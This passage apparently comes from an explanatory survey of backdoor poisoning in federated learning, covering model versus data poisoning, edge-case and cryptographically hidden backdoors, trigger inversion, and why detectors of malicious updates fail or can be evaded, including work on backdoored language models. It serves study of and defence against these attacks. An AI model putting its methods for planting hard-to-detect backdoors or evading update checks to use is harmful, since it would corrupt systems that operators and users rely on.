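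Much the same is true of FCBA, the 2024 attack with long-lasting backdoors, in which 14 malicious clients each use a different combination of trigger pieces. On Fashion-MNIST with a convolutional network, increasing the number of malicious clients from one to 14 raised the success rate, measured after 100 honest rounds, by 83.4 percentage points. Giving the clients different combinations instead of the whole trigger added 1.9 points.

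Splitting the trigger did help in one layout, with the four bars in the corners of the picture rather than close together as in the original attack. In that layout, the split trigger beat the whole one in every repetition on CIFAR-10, by an average of 16.6 points after the honest rounds with ResNet-18. It also survived Neural Cleanse better, a repair method that reconstructs a likely trigger and retrains the model to ignore it. After the repair, the split backdoor worked 58.4% of the time and the whole one 35.4%. In the original layout, the split trigger had no advantage against three defences that filter or reweight updates during training. It succeeded 3.0 to 8.8% of the time on CIFAR-10, and the whole trigger 9.4 to 27.7%.

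Splitting the trigger also changes what the model learns. In models trained on separate bars, the most effective single bar achieved a median of 86% of the full pattern's success rate, compared with 19% in models trained on the whole trigger. The attack seems to create several triggers that each partly work instead of one that needs all its parts.

These experiments covered only patterns added to images, with five repetitions per condition. The researchers planned the corner layout and several other tests after seeing the main results, so those parts are exploratory. The finding about extra clients is better supported because it held in every repetition.

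### Were the budgets equal?

The same test applies to comparisons of model and data poisoning. In the single-round attack of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the model poisoner and the data poisoner each get one malicious client, one round and one update. The model poisoner's scaled update carries far more weight, but the comparison is still fair because only a model poisoner has the power to scale.

For the figures of 1% against 20% and 0.01% against 2.5%, the researchers fixed the result and looked for the number of clients each attack needed to reach it. The difference in client numbers is the finding, so it isn't a flaw here as it was in the distributed attack. The table works out the rest of the budget, assuming random selection over 100 rounds and using the 2.5% figure.

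| | CIFAR-10, model poisoning | CIFAR-10, data poisoning | Reddit, model poisoning | Reddit, data poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious clients | 1 | 20 | 8 | 2,080 |
| Expected malicious updates | 10 | 200 | 1 | 250 |
| Scaling factor | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Total weight, in unscaled updates | 1,000 | 200 | 100 | 250 |

Data poisoning needed 20 times as many malicious clients as model poisoning on CIFAR-10 and 250 times as many on Reddit. The gap is much smaller on Reddit, and reversed on CIFAR-10, when the attacks are compared by the total weight of their malicious updates. Data poisoning then needed only a fifth as much weight as model poisoning on CIFAR-10 and two and a half times as much on Reddit. Most of the difference in client numbers therefore seems to come from scaling, which gives one malicious client roughly the effect of a hundred unscaled ones even if its poisoned update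 is no better than theirs.

The CIFAR-10 experiment put the data poisoners at a disadvantage in two ways. The operator's global learning rate was low, so the global model moved only a tenth of the way towards the average of the local models in each round. The model poisoner's scaling factor of 100 cancelled this slowdown, but the data poisoners had to build up their backdoor at a tenth of the speed. The success rate was also averaged over all 100 rounds, which lowers the figure for an attack that starts slowly, even if it works in the end.

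Other features of the experiment could have made the factor of 20 too low. As the paper describes the baseline, malicious clients can change their learning rate and number of passes, which a pure data poisoner can't do. And in a system with 100 clients, an attacker must control at least 1% of them, so the experiment could not show whether model replacement would have worked with less. The true factor could therefore be higher or lower than 20, and there is no reason to expect the same factor in another system. Bagdasaryan and colleagues say that the baseline gets much weaker as the number of clients per round grows, while model replacement does not.

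The sandal test of Bhagoji and colleagues gave the two attackers the most evenly matched resources. Each controlled one client out of ten and took part in every round. The data poisoner had more poisoned samples, with 1,000 copies of the picture to the model poisoner's one. But training lasted at most 40 rounds and the attack targeted only one picture, so the test is weak evidence about attackers with more time or a proper trigger.

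### What each kind of control adds

A model poisoner has an advantage because it can scale its updates, train for longer and coordinate with other malicious clients. The ideal experiment would give the same clients one of these abilities at a time. No study discussed here does this fully, but some recent results isolate the effects of some abilities.

Scaling has the largest effect on how quickly a backdoor appears. In Lian and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments with ResNet-18, one scaled update gave the backdoor a success rate of at least 90%, while about 20 unscaled updates gave it 51.5%.

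Longer training makes a smaller difference. While choosing their settings, Lian and colleagues had four malicious clients make two, four or six passes over their CIFAR-10 data. Honest clients made two passes, so the two-pass case is pure data poisoning. The success rate was 72.7% with two passes, 81.5% with four and 83.8% with six. These figures come from a single trial run.

*A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (Lai, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on coordination. It starts from a weakness of data poisoning when clients' data differ. Each malicious client trains on its own examples as well as the poisoned ones, so the malicious updates point in different directions, as honest updates do, and partly cancel. Twenty updates of length 1 add up to length 20 if they point the same way, but only to about 4.5 if they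 are all at right angles to one another. This calculation exaggerates the problem, because the malicious clients are all teaching the same backdoor and the part their updates share still adds up.

In the attack that Lai and colleagues propose, the attacker first trains one backdoored model and gives it to all the malicious clients. Whenever the server selects a malicious client, the client sends the difference between the backdoored model and the current global model, shrunk by up to 10%. All the malicious updates therefore pull the global model towards the same backdoored model. The clients do not scale up their updates, although the difference between two separately trained models may well be larger than an ordinary update.

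The researchers tested their attack on a text dataset with 5,600 clients, 1% of them malicious, and the server selected 1% of all clients per round. The attack's success rate was on average 25.56% higher than that of the best competing attack, plain data poisoning. Data poisoning did better than both model replacement and the distributed attack, even though all of them used the same share of malicious clients.

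This is consistent with the subset argument, because a model poisoner could have sent the data poisoner's updates, and the winning attack was itself a form of model poisoning. But it shows that model replacement is not always the right choice. One likely reason is that training began from random weights, so many malicious updates came early, when replacement works badly. Extra malicious clients also mattered less here than in the experiments of Lian and colleagues. Raising the malicious share from 0.1% to 1% changed the results of both data poisoning and model replacement only modestly.

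### When poisoned data is enough

Data poisoning has to build up over many rounds, and honest training wears it down in between. Take a single weight again and measure its position on a scale from 0 (the clean value) to 1 (the attacker's target). In every round, malicious updates move it a fraction s of the remaining way towards 1, and honest updates move it a fraction h of the way back towards 0. It settles where the two effects balance:

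position = s / (s + h)

With plain averaging and random client selection, s is on average at most the share of malicious clients, say 0.04 for four clients out of 100. If honest training never touches the weight (h = 0), the weight moves 98% of the way to the attacker's target in 100 rounds. If h is 0.01, it settles 80% of the way there, and if h is 0.36, 10%. A fully scaled update makes s equal to 1 for one round, so the honest clients' updates hardly matter until afterwards. Real backdoors depend on many weights, but the formula gives a rough idea of what a data poisoner needs.

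Repeated participation is the most important condition. On handwritten digits, the malicious clients of Lian and colleagues used only data poisoning, sending unscaled updates and training for as many passes as honest clients. One malicious client in 100, selected about 20 times, achieved a success rate of 86.7% with a fully connected network and 41.5% with a convolutional one. Four clients achieved 99.3% and 92.0%, and their backdoor still worked 97.5% and 67.3% of the time after 100 rounds with only honest clients. These results suggest that the old figure of 20% for data poisoning was due to its experimental setting. On CIFAR-10, too, 4% of the clients achieved a success rate of 72.7% with no control over training, although the trigger there was a pixel pattern and the attack lasted 200 rounds.

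The second condition is that honest clients have no examples that contradict the backdoor, which keeps h low. No honest client in these experiments had pictures with the four bars. In the sandal test, however, the nine honest clients together had thousands of clothing pictures, including many correctly labelled sandals, and the attacker's sandal had no feature that set it apart from those. Every honest update trained the model to classify such a picture as a sandal. This probably explains why data poisoning failed there even though the malicious client took part in every round and contributed a tenth of the average.

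Small rounds help a data poisoner as well, because an unscaled update counts for a tenth of the average among ten clients and a thousandth among 1,000. If the server picks clients at random from a fixed population, though, it picks each client less often when rounds are smaller, and on average the two effects cancel. The advantage remains in a small federation where every client takes part in every round. One malicious hospital out of ten would contribute about a tenth of every average, and poisoned records could well be enough if the trigger never appears in the other nine hospitals' data.

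In the phone keyboard example, an attacker who poisons the data on one of ten million phones can expect the server to select that phone once in 10,000 rounds, and its update then makes up a thousandth of the average. To control 4% of clients, the share that was enough in the image experiments, the attacker would need 400,000 phones.

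## Why do accuracy tests miss a backdoor that targets one task?

An accuracy test runs the finished global model on a test set and counts the correct answers. A backdoor adds mistakes only on inputs with the trigger, and the test set usually contains very few or none of these, so the score barely changes. An untargeted attack is easier to detect. If malicious clients reduce an image classifier's accuracy from 90% to 60%, a test on 10,000 pictures shows 3,000 extra mistakes, and the tester can see that something went wrong without knowing anything about the attack.

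### How much accuracy a backdoor costs

Let q be the share of test inputs that have the trigger. Let a be a clean model's accuracy on those inputs and b the backdoored model's accuracy on them. If the two models do equally well on everything else, then

loss of accuracy = q × (a − b)

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 pictures, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues found 30 green cars among them, so q = 30/60,000 = 0.0005. Even if the clean model classifies every green car correctly and the backdoored model misclassifies them all, accuracy falls by only 0.05 percentage points, or five extra mistakes on 10,000 test pictures.

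Five mistakes would go unnoticed because chance alone usually changes the score by more than that. A classifier that is right 90% of the time typically scores about 0.3 points above or below 90% on a random set of 10,000 pictures (a difference of about 30 pictures). Training adds more variation. *Beyond Corner Patches* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026) measured accuracy over the last ten rounds of several training runs without malicious clients. The standard deviation was about 0.3 points on a traffic-sign task and between 1.0 and 2.5 points on a hair-colour task.

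The same researchers planted semantic backdoors in both tasks. Two of the eight clients were malicious, and every client took part in every round. In the hair-colour task, the malicious clients labelled everyone in sunglasses as black-haired. In the traffic-sign task, they mislabelled stop signs with a small blue cap above them. The table shows the results with federated averaging.

| Task and network | Accuracy with honest clients only | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
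|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour, ResNet-18 | 86.0% | 84.5% | 81.3% |
| Hair colour, VGG-16 | 84.3% | 87.0% | 91.7% |
| Traffic signs, VGG-16 | 96.8% | 97.4% | 100% |

In two of the three rows, the backdoored model scored better than the clean one. Herath and colleagues explain that the clean model learned from only six clients' data, while the backdoored model also learned from correctly labelled pictures contributed by the malicious clients. This gave the backdoored model a slight advantage, which could hide a small loss of accuracy caused by the backdoor.

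A backdoor can lower accuracy noticeably. When the server used a robust aggregation rule called Multi-Krum, hair-colour accuracy with ResNet-18 was 79.5% under attack and 87.5% without malicious clients. But a real operator has only one training run. If it ends at 79.5%, the operator has no attack-free run to compare it with, and could easily blame the aggregation rule or the clients' data.

The formula also shows why rare triggers are safer for the attacker. If one test picture in 20 showed someone in sunglasses, the backdoor could lower accuracy by up to about four percentage points, and a tester who looked at those pictures separately would find it at once.

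### Testing without knowing the target

Anyone who knew that the attacker had chosen green cars could expose the backdoor with a few photographs of them. But the tester doesn't know the target, which could just as well be cars with racing stripes, people in a certain hat, or a phrase.

Testers cannot check a keyboard's word-prediction model on every possible phrase. The model of Bagdasaryan and colleagues had a dictionary of 50,000 words, which allows about 6 × 10^18 phrases of four words (the length of "pasta from Astoria is"). At a million phrases per second, testing them all would take about 200,000 years. A tester could skip most of these phrases because they are nonsense, but would still have to recognise a bad suggestion. Bagdasaryan and colleagues put the best achievable accuracy of word prediction at about 20%, so even a clean model's first suggestion differs from the word the user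 typed about four times out of five. A backdoor's suggestion can also look sensible, such as a restaurant's name after "my favorite restaurant is".

Random spot checks also miss wrong behaviour on inputs that are rare in the data, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) point out in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. When green cars make up 0.05% of pictures, a random sample of 1,000 has a 61% chance of containing none. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one needs about 6,000 pictures. A classifier with 90% accuracy makes about 600 ordinary mistakes on those, and a misclassified green car would be one more. If the trigger is an artificial pattern, such as the four bars in a corner, ordinary test pictures won't reveal the backdoor however many are used, because none of them contains the pattern.

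Federated learning makes this worse because the server doesn't have the clients' data. In ordinary training, the developer can search the training set for strange labels or set aside part of it for testing. In federated learning, the developer has to test on public or donated data, which can differ a lot from what the clients have. The test set may never include an expression that a few thousand users use every day.

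Finally, large networks have room for a backdoor alongside the main task. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Attack of the Tails* by varying the size of two networks. A backdoor was easier to plant in a wide version of an image network than in the standard version, and harder in a thin one. The trend was the same in a network that classified tweets as positive or negative. But shrinking the network is a poor defence because it also lowered accuracy on the main task.

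### Backdoors on rare inputs

Wang and colleagues observed that a backdoor is best hidden in inputs that nobody checks, and they call such attacks edge-case backdoors. The trigger inputs are natural and a clean model would normally classify them correctly, but they hardly ever appear in training or test data. Formally, a set of examples is edge-case if each input has a probability of at most p, for some small p above zero. The researchers exclude p = 0 because software can more easily detect inputs that lie entirely outside the data.

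They tried this on five tasks:

| Task and data | Clients | Trigger inputs | Attacker's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, CIFAR-10 | 200 | Southwest Airlines planes | "Truck" |
| Digit recognition, EMNIST | 3,383 | Sevens from old Swedish church records | "1" |
| Image classification, ImageNet | 1,000 | People in traditional Cretan costume | An unrelated class |
| Sentiment of tweets, Sentiment140 | 1,948 | Positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | "Negative" |
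| Next-word prediction, Reddit | 80,000 | Unfinished sentences about Athens | A word that makes the sentence unflattering |

The attacks used a modest amount of poisoned data. The longer preprint of *Attack of the Tails* (2020) reports that the researchers downloaded 245 photographs of Southwest planes. They used 196 for the attack and 49 to test it, and added rotated copies to both sets. For the digits, the attacker mixed 66 Swedish sevens with 100 ordinary digits.

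The basic attack was data poisoning, in which the malicious client could only choose its training data. One such client taking part in every tenth round, or every fourth for ImageNet, was enough to plant the backdoor in all five tasks. On CIFAR-10, the attack also worked when only 0.5 to 1% of clients were malicious and the server picked clients at random. Less frequent participation slowed the attack, but the backdoor still built up if training went on long enough. Data poisoning worked much better in these experiments than in those from 2018. Wang and colleagues attribute the earlier failures partly to attackers using too few rare examples.

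The researchers then gave some honest clients similar inputs with the correct labels. When the attacker held half of these examples and about 2% of the honest clients shared the rest, the attack weakened but remained fairly strong. When the attacker held only a tenth and about 5% of the honest clients shared the rest, it weakened further.

An attacker on a real system needs inputs that are rare across the whole population of clients. CIFAR-10 has no pictures of Southwest planes, but many of the millions of phones in a real system would, and many of those pictures would presumably have correct labels. Results with these planes may therefore not carry over fully to real systems. Sevens handwritten by nineteenth-century Swedish priests are a better example of a rare input.

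Wang and colleagues also tested the attack against five defences, including norm clipping, Krum, Multi-Krum and RFA. Krum keeps only the update closest to the others, Multi-Krum keeps several such updates, and RFA takes a kind of median. Model poisoners who kept their updates close enough to the global model got past all four. Krum sometimes even helped them, because when it chose the malicious update, it discarded every honest one. Data poisoners had more trouble. On CIFAR-10, they got past norm clipping and RFA but failed against Krum and Multi-Krum. On the tweets, only Krum stopped them.

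The fifth defence adds a little random noise to the global model. The noise weakened the backdoor, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures, and even more on correctly labelled pictures of Southwest planes.

Krum succeeded against data poisoning, but it also shut out honest clients with unusual data, so the server lost examples it needed to get unusual inputs right. The researchers gave correctly labelled Southwest planes to ten honest clients, and Krum never used an update from any of them. In another test, one honest client had 588 extra, correctly labelled pictures of planes from another airline, WOW. Krum rejected both that client and the attacker, and the resulting model was bad at recognising WOW planes.

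### Is it hard to prove that a model is clean?

Wang and colleagues support their experiments with mathematical results. The first links backdoors to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that an unmodified model misclassifies them. Suppose that changing each of k rare inputs by at most ε would make the unmodified model give the output the attacker wants. Then, under certain assumptions, the attacker can get the same output on the unaltered inputs by changing the weights of a single layer.

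The proof is short. The chosen layer multiplies whatever it receives by a matrix of weights, W. The attacker looks for a new matrix W′ that satisfies two conditions:

- For every ordinary example, W′ gives the same result as W.
- For every rare input, W′ gives the result that W would have given for the altered version.

The later layers stay as they are, so they carry the ordinary examples to the right answer and the rare ones to the attacker's answer. The size of the necessary change is at most

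ε√k / ρ

where ρ measures how distinct the examples are from one another when they reach the layer. If small alterations fool the clean model, a small change to its weights can be enough for a backdoor. Defending against backdoors is therefore at least as hard as defending against adversarial examples, which no one knew how to do in general.

The assumptions are restrictive, though. The theorem covers fully connected networks, and the two conditions always have a solution only if the examples are linearly independent at that layer (none is a weighted sum of the others). This requires the layer to have at least as many inputs as there are examples. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, but the last layer of the network in the study has 512 inputs. The theorem also proves only that suitable weights exist, not that a client could find them or that they would survive averaging.

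The second result is about detection. Suppose the defender has both the network f and a function g that gives the right answer for every input. Looking for a backdoor then means looking for an input on which f and g differ. Wang and colleagues prove that deciding whether such an input exists is NP-hard. Roughly, this means no known method solves every case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt there is one.

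The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle asks whether a list of variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition in a given set holds. For any such puzzle, one can quickly build a network f that outputs 1 at every solution, or 0 for all inputs if the puzzle has no solution. If g is a network that always outputs 0, then f and g differ exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Anyone who could always tell whether f and g differ could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle.

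Even though detecting backdoors is NP-hard, the ones malicious clients plant could all be easy to find. NP-hardness concerns a problem's hardest cases, and other cases can be easy. For example, if half of all assignments solve a particular logic puzzle, trying ten at random will find a solution 99.9% of the time. The proof uses networks that encode arbitrary logic puzzles, whereas a malicious client creates a backdoor by training on mislabelled pictures or text.

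The theorem's question, whether f and g differ anywhere, is also slightly odd. No real tester has a function that gives the right answer for every input, and a tester who had one wouldn't need the network. Every real classifier also makes some mistakes, so the answer is always yes. A tester wants to know whether someone put one of those mistakes there on purpose.

The third result concerns defenders who search by following gradients, changing an input step by step in whichever direction changes the model's output most. Wang and colleagues construct two tiny networks that both output zero unless the average of the input's n numbers exceeds a cut-off. Below the cut-off, the gradient of both networks is zero, so a search that starts there has no direction to follow.

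The printed proof sets the cut-off at 1/2 and claims that inputs whose average is above it are extremely rare. This is wrong because the numbers are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so their average exceeds 1/2 about half the time. A cut-off of 3/4 repairs the proof, because the share of inputs above it is at most e^(−n/8), which is less than 1 in 10^42 for a greyscale picture of 784 pixels.

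Even with this repair, the result is only an illustration. Real networks are not perfectly flat around the trigger. The two networks in the illustration also have only one unit each, so anyone who read the weights instead of following gradients would immediately see that the cut-offs differ.

### Backdoors protected by cryptography

Goldwasser and colleagues prove a stronger result by constructing backdoors that no efficient method can find. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can tell any customer how to change an application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves the loan.

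Their first construction works for any model and uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can check one. The company builds a signature check into the model. If certain minor details of an input form a valid signature, the model gives the company's chosen output, and otherwise it behaves like the original. A tester who can only submit inputs and read outputs would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two models differ. The backdoored model will therefore do as well as the original on any practical accuracy test. Even someone who has seen several backdoored applications can't make a new one.

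Someone who reads the weights might spot the signature check, but the second construction hides the backdoor from them too. The company runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish the result from a clean model, even with access to all the weights and training data. But the proof covers only two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer of random weights.

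In both constructions, the attacker trains the model. A malicious client in federated learning has much less control, because the server chooses the starting weights and the client can only contribute updates. Model replacement comes closest to full control, since it lets the client choose all the weights for one round. But the client still has to work with the existing network, and the proofs don't show that a signature check could be added to it. A backdoor for green cars also wouldn't be undetectable in this sense, because the definition requires that triggered inputs practically never occur in ordinary data, and green cars do.

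Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that backdoors made by data poisoning can be detected, because statistical methods can find traces of the poisoned examples. But defenders have normally looked for these traces in the training data, which a federated server doesn't have.

Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if a backdoor enters a model only through the labels of poisoned examples, the rule that decides which inputs are triggers cannot be both easy for an attacker to install and impossible for a defender to work out. The attacker's training procedure takes labelled examples of triggered and ordinary inputs and produces a model that tells them apart. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and get a model that also tells them apart.

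Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the rule was easy to learn, but did no better than chance when the rule was as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem is to solve.

This is only partly reassuring for federated learning. The theorem doesn't cover attackers who write the trigger rule directly into the weights, which a model poisoner can do in principle. It may cover a model poisoner who trains on mislabelled examples and scales up the resulting update, but Kaneko did not study averaging or honest clients. The defender also needs labelled examples of triggered inputs, which a tester lacks before anyone has discovered the backdoor. Kaneko stresses that reconstructing a trigger rule is a different task from detecting that a backdoor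 exists. His result is most useful after users have reported misclassifications, such as green cars labelled as birds.

### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion tries to find a backdoor without any triggered examples. The best-known method is Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign that class to nearly every picture. In symbols, it replaces each picture x with

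(1 − m) · x + m · p

where p is a pattern and m is a mask that determines which pixels the pattern covers. The search adjusts p and m to push as many pictures as possible into the chosen class while keeping the mask small.

Making a clean model classify every picture as a bird should take a large patch. If an attacker has taught the model that four small bars mean "bird", a patch about the size of those bars is enough. Suppose the search needs between 100 and 150 pixels for nine of the ten classes and only 20 for "bird". The defender then suspects that the backdoor targets "bird", and can use the patch as an approximate trigger to retrain the model.

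The method depends on the trigger being a small, fixed change that works on almost any picture, which semantic triggers are not. No single patch turns cars of every shape and position green, and a green frog shouldn't be classified as a bird anyway. Likewise, the blue cap in Herath and colleagues' experiments was paired only with stop signs, so it may do nothing on other signs, and a search for a patch that works on all signs could miss it.

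Another obstacle is that Neural Cleanse needs a separate search for each possible output. CIFAR-10 requires ten searches, but a keyboard with a 50,000-word dictionary would require 50,000. Words are also harder to search than pixels because they can't be changed gradually, the way a pixel can be darkened. Bagdasaryan and colleagues concluded that Neural Cleanse works only for pixel patterns in image classifiers with few classes, and that even there an attacker who knows about the defence can evade it.

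Researchers have since extended trigger inversion beyond images. In one of Kaneko's experiments, an existing inversion method supplied the labels that the defender needed to reconstruct a trigger rule in a language model. This worked for rules of up to moderate complexity, but the defender needed more examples than with exact labels, and the number of extra examples grew as the rules became more complex.

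Lian and colleagues found that even a pixel pattern, in their case bars in the corners of the picture, can survive the repair. The split trigger may have survived better than the whole one because the model also responded to parts of the pattern, so the search had several partial triggers to find instead of one.

### Looking inside the model

Inspecting how a model reaches its decisions might expose a backdoor even when its outputs look normal. Bhagoji and colleagues tried this with their image of a sandal that the attacked model classified as a sneaker. They trained one model with ten honest clients and another with nine honest clients and a malicious one. Then they applied a range of interpretability methods, most of which highlight the pixels that mattered for the model's decision. The highlighted images for the two models were almost impossible to tell apart by eye, although one model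 gave the right label and the other gave the attacker's label.

The published comparison shows a single example, which the researchers judged visually, so it is weak evidence about interpretability in general. The result is also not very surprising for this pair of classes, because the outline of a shoe matters whether the answer is "sandal" or "sneaker". A map of important pixels shows which parts of the image influenced the prediction, but not why they led to one class rather than the other. The attack also had no trigger, so there was no suspicious patch for the maps to highlight. A real tester would be worse off than the researchers, who already knew which sandal to look at.

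A backdoor can be visible in a model's internal representations if the tester has the right inputs. Herath and colleagues plotted how a hair-colour model trained under attack represented each picture just before the final classification step. With their strongest attack, many pictures of people in sunglasses had moved into the region for black hair. The shift is easy to see in the plot, but the researchers needed pictures of people in sunglasses and had to know to mark them.

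## Why is a malicious update hard to tell from an honest one?

A backdoor is hard to find in a finished model without knowing the trigger. The server might have a better chance of detecting the attack during training, when a malicious client has to send an update. With model replacement, that update's norm can be a hundred times that of an honest one. But secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, and even without it, honest updates differ so much from one another that a malicious one may not stand out.

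### Privacy protection hides the evidence

An update can reveal what its client typed, so an operator who lets the server read every update gives up much of the privacy that federated learning is supposed to provide. Attacks that reconstruct clients' data from their updates are still a threat, and *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) studies how to detect them. Secure aggregation prevents such attacks on single clients. According to Raj P V and colleagues, a dishonest server can inspect clients' updates only where secure aggregation is absent. Secure aggregation also stops an honest server from inspecting each client's update to look for attackers.

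Bagdasaryan and colleagues conclude that under secure aggregation the server can't detect that a round included a malicious model or find out who sent it. The first claim is a little too strong, because the server still receives the sum of the updates. Honest updates are almost at right angles to one another, so the sum of 1,000 of them, each of length 1, has a length of only about 32 (the square root of 1,000). If one client multiplies its update by 1,000, the sum has a length of about 1,000. An operator who monitored this length would notice and could discard the whole round. A weaker attack spread over many rounds would not stand out from the sum's normal variation.

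The second claim holds. In the keyboard example, the server knows which 1,000 phones took part in the suspicious round, but any of them could have sent the malicious update. The operator therefore can't ban the attacker, and discarding the round would also discard the updates from 999 honest phones. If the attack recurred, the operator could look for a phone that took part in every suspicious round, but with ten million phones, the server selects each one only about once in 10,000 rounds.

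A cryptographic protocol could in principle check each hidden update before adding it to the sum. Bagdasaryan and colleagues called doing this securely and efficiently a difficult open problem. Later protocols can verify that a hidden update stays within a length limit, but checking for a backdoor is much harder because someone must first define what distinguishes a malicious update from an honest one.

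### Length

Without secure aggregation, the server sees every update. The simplest test measures an update's length, which is how far training moved the client's model from the global model. A fully scaled malicious update is usually too long to pass.

The more honest updates vary in length, the harder it is to detect a malicious update by its length. Suppose honest lengths follow a bell curve with a mean of 10, and a malicious update has length 14. If the standard deviation is 1, only about three honest updates in 100,000 are longer than the malicious one, so the server can easily set a limit that rejects it and almost no honest updates. If the standard deviation is 4, about 16% of honest updates are longer, so any limit that catches the malicious update also rejects at least about 160 honest clients in a round of 1,000.

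An update's length partly reflects how much the client's data differ from the current model's predictions. Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured this for backdoors that complete the phrase "pasta from Astoria is" with a word the attacker chooses. The malicious update had a length of 37 for the common word "amazing", 53 for "delicious" and 90 for the rarer "palatable". Honest people who write in unexpected ways should also produce long updates, since the model predicts their words less accurately.

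Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Coward*, compared the lengths of malicious and honest updates. They divided CIFAR-10 very unevenly among 100 clients, and ten random clients took part in each round. One of the 100 was training a pixel-pattern backdoor. Its updates were on average slightly shorter than those of most honest clients. Its dataset was also unremarkable in size and class mix, whereas some honest clients had a lot of data and a very lopsided mix. Detectors most often mistook honest clients for attackers when those clients' updates were long and varied a lot in length from round to round.

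### Direction

Another test compares the directions of two updates, u and v, by their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of two updates is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Multiplying an update by 100 doesn't change its direction, so this test can't detect scaling. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that honest updates were almost at right angles to one another, with hardly any variation, and that a malicious update did not stand out among them.

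Some detectors look for updates that are too similar, because an attacker who controls several clients may send nearly the same update from each. They can't catch a lone attacker. In Li and colleagues' tests on a 100-class image dataset, one such detector, FoolsGold, flagged no clients when only one was malicious. These detectors can also wrongly flag honest clients whose users write alike, such as colleagues who send the same standard replies all day.

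The server can also compare each client's local model, rather than its update, with the global model. Suppose the global model has length 10 and an honest client adds an update of length 1 at right angles to it. The cosine similarity between the local and global models is 0.995. If the client multiplies the update by 100, the similarity drops to 0.1. Bagdasaryan and colleagues accept that this comparison can detect plain scaling. In this example, though, the angle depends only on the length of the update, so the test would reject the same honest clients that a limit on update length would reject.

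### Clustering

Clustering defenses group similar updates and treat small groups and outliers as suspicious. They work well if honest updates form one tight group. In training a phone keyboard model, updates from 30 people who switch between English and Welsh mid-sentence could form their own small group, while an update from an attacker who trains mostly on ordinary English might end up in the large one.

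Bagdasaryan and colleagues expected clustering to discard many of the clients with the most interesting data. They also noted that the method they examined assumes the attacker poisons every round, although one round can be enough. Li and colleagues plotted the last-layer weights of the local models and found that the honest models were widely scattered. The backdoored models lay among them, at a moderate distance from the global model and in a direction that did not stand out.

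### Accuracy of each submitted model

The server can also add a single update to the global model and test the result on its own labelled data. Scaling often ruins a local model, as in the earlier example of a weight at 30.5, so very low accuracy looks like good evidence of an attack.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues audited honest clients in this way. In their CIFAR-10 task, they followed 100 rounds of training from round 10,000, when the global model was already 91% accurate. This should have favoured the test, because local models become more like the global model as training converges. Even so, 28 of the 100 clients submitted a model with 10% accuracy at least once. The task has ten equally common classes, so a model that gives the same answer for every picture scores 10%.

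The mistakes in honest clients' models probably come from the uneven mix of classes on each client and the high local learning rate. A client whose images are mostly cats and frogs can easily train its model to stop recognising lorries in a couple of passes over the data. Averaging the clients' updates then cancels out most of these mistakes.

The 28% is the share of clients that submitted at least one model with 10% accuracy, not the share of updates. The server received 1,000 updates in all, from ten clients per round, and the paper doesn't say how many had 10% accuracy. If each of the 28 clients submitted only one such model, those models made up 2.8% of updates. None of these clients failed every time, so a client that submits a useless model in one round may submit a good one in another. Bagdasaryan and colleagues say that excluding all these contributions would have produced a poor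 global model, but they give no accuracy figure for it.

### A test works until the attacker prepares for it

Simple tests catch some attacks. Bhagoji and colleagues found that two tests could detect plain boosting, the simplest version of their sandal attack. In the first, the server compares the accuracy of the model produced by one client's update with that of the model produced by all the other updates combined. The malicious client's model never came within 10% of the global model's accuracy, so a server with that threshold would have caught it every time. In the second, the server compares one update's distances from the others with the distances among those others.

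The conditions made detection easier for the server, because the randomly divided data made honest updates unusually similar and the malicious client ignored the main task. Bhagoji and colleagues also warn that too strict an accuracy threshold would flag honest clients, because their data and training naturally vary.

An attacker who knows the test can train the malicious update to pass it as well as to carry the backdoor. The accuracy test caught the malicious client in every round when the attack ignored the test. When Bhagoji and colleagues trained the update to pass it, the test accepted the client in ten of 15 rounds at the same threshold. A further version of the attack passed both tests in almost every round. If a published test catches 95% of attacks in experiments where the attacker ignored it, that rate is little guide to how often it would catch an attacker who has read the paper.

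Passing a test can make an attack less effective, so even a test that catches no attackers may limit the damage they can do in one round. The version that passed both tests planted the sandal error more slowly. In the experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the backdoor could not fully succeed for some trigger sentences while the malicious model stayed close to the global one.

Some recent detectors combine many measurements in the hope that an attacker can't satisfy all of them at once. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) describes one such detector and an attack meant to evade it, and the detector rejected every malicious update. This is encouraging, but the same researchers designed both the detector and the attack, and their attacker couldn't see the records the server keeps on each client. They leave attackers who optimise directly against one part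 of those records to future work.

### Detection gets worse as clients differ more

Researchers usually control heterogeneity with the Dirichlet parameter, α. The smaller α is, the more unevenly the classes are divided among clients. In one of Subramanian and colleagues' experiments with α = 0.3, a client's most common class made up about 46% of its pictures on average. It would be about 10% if every client had the same mix of the ten classes.

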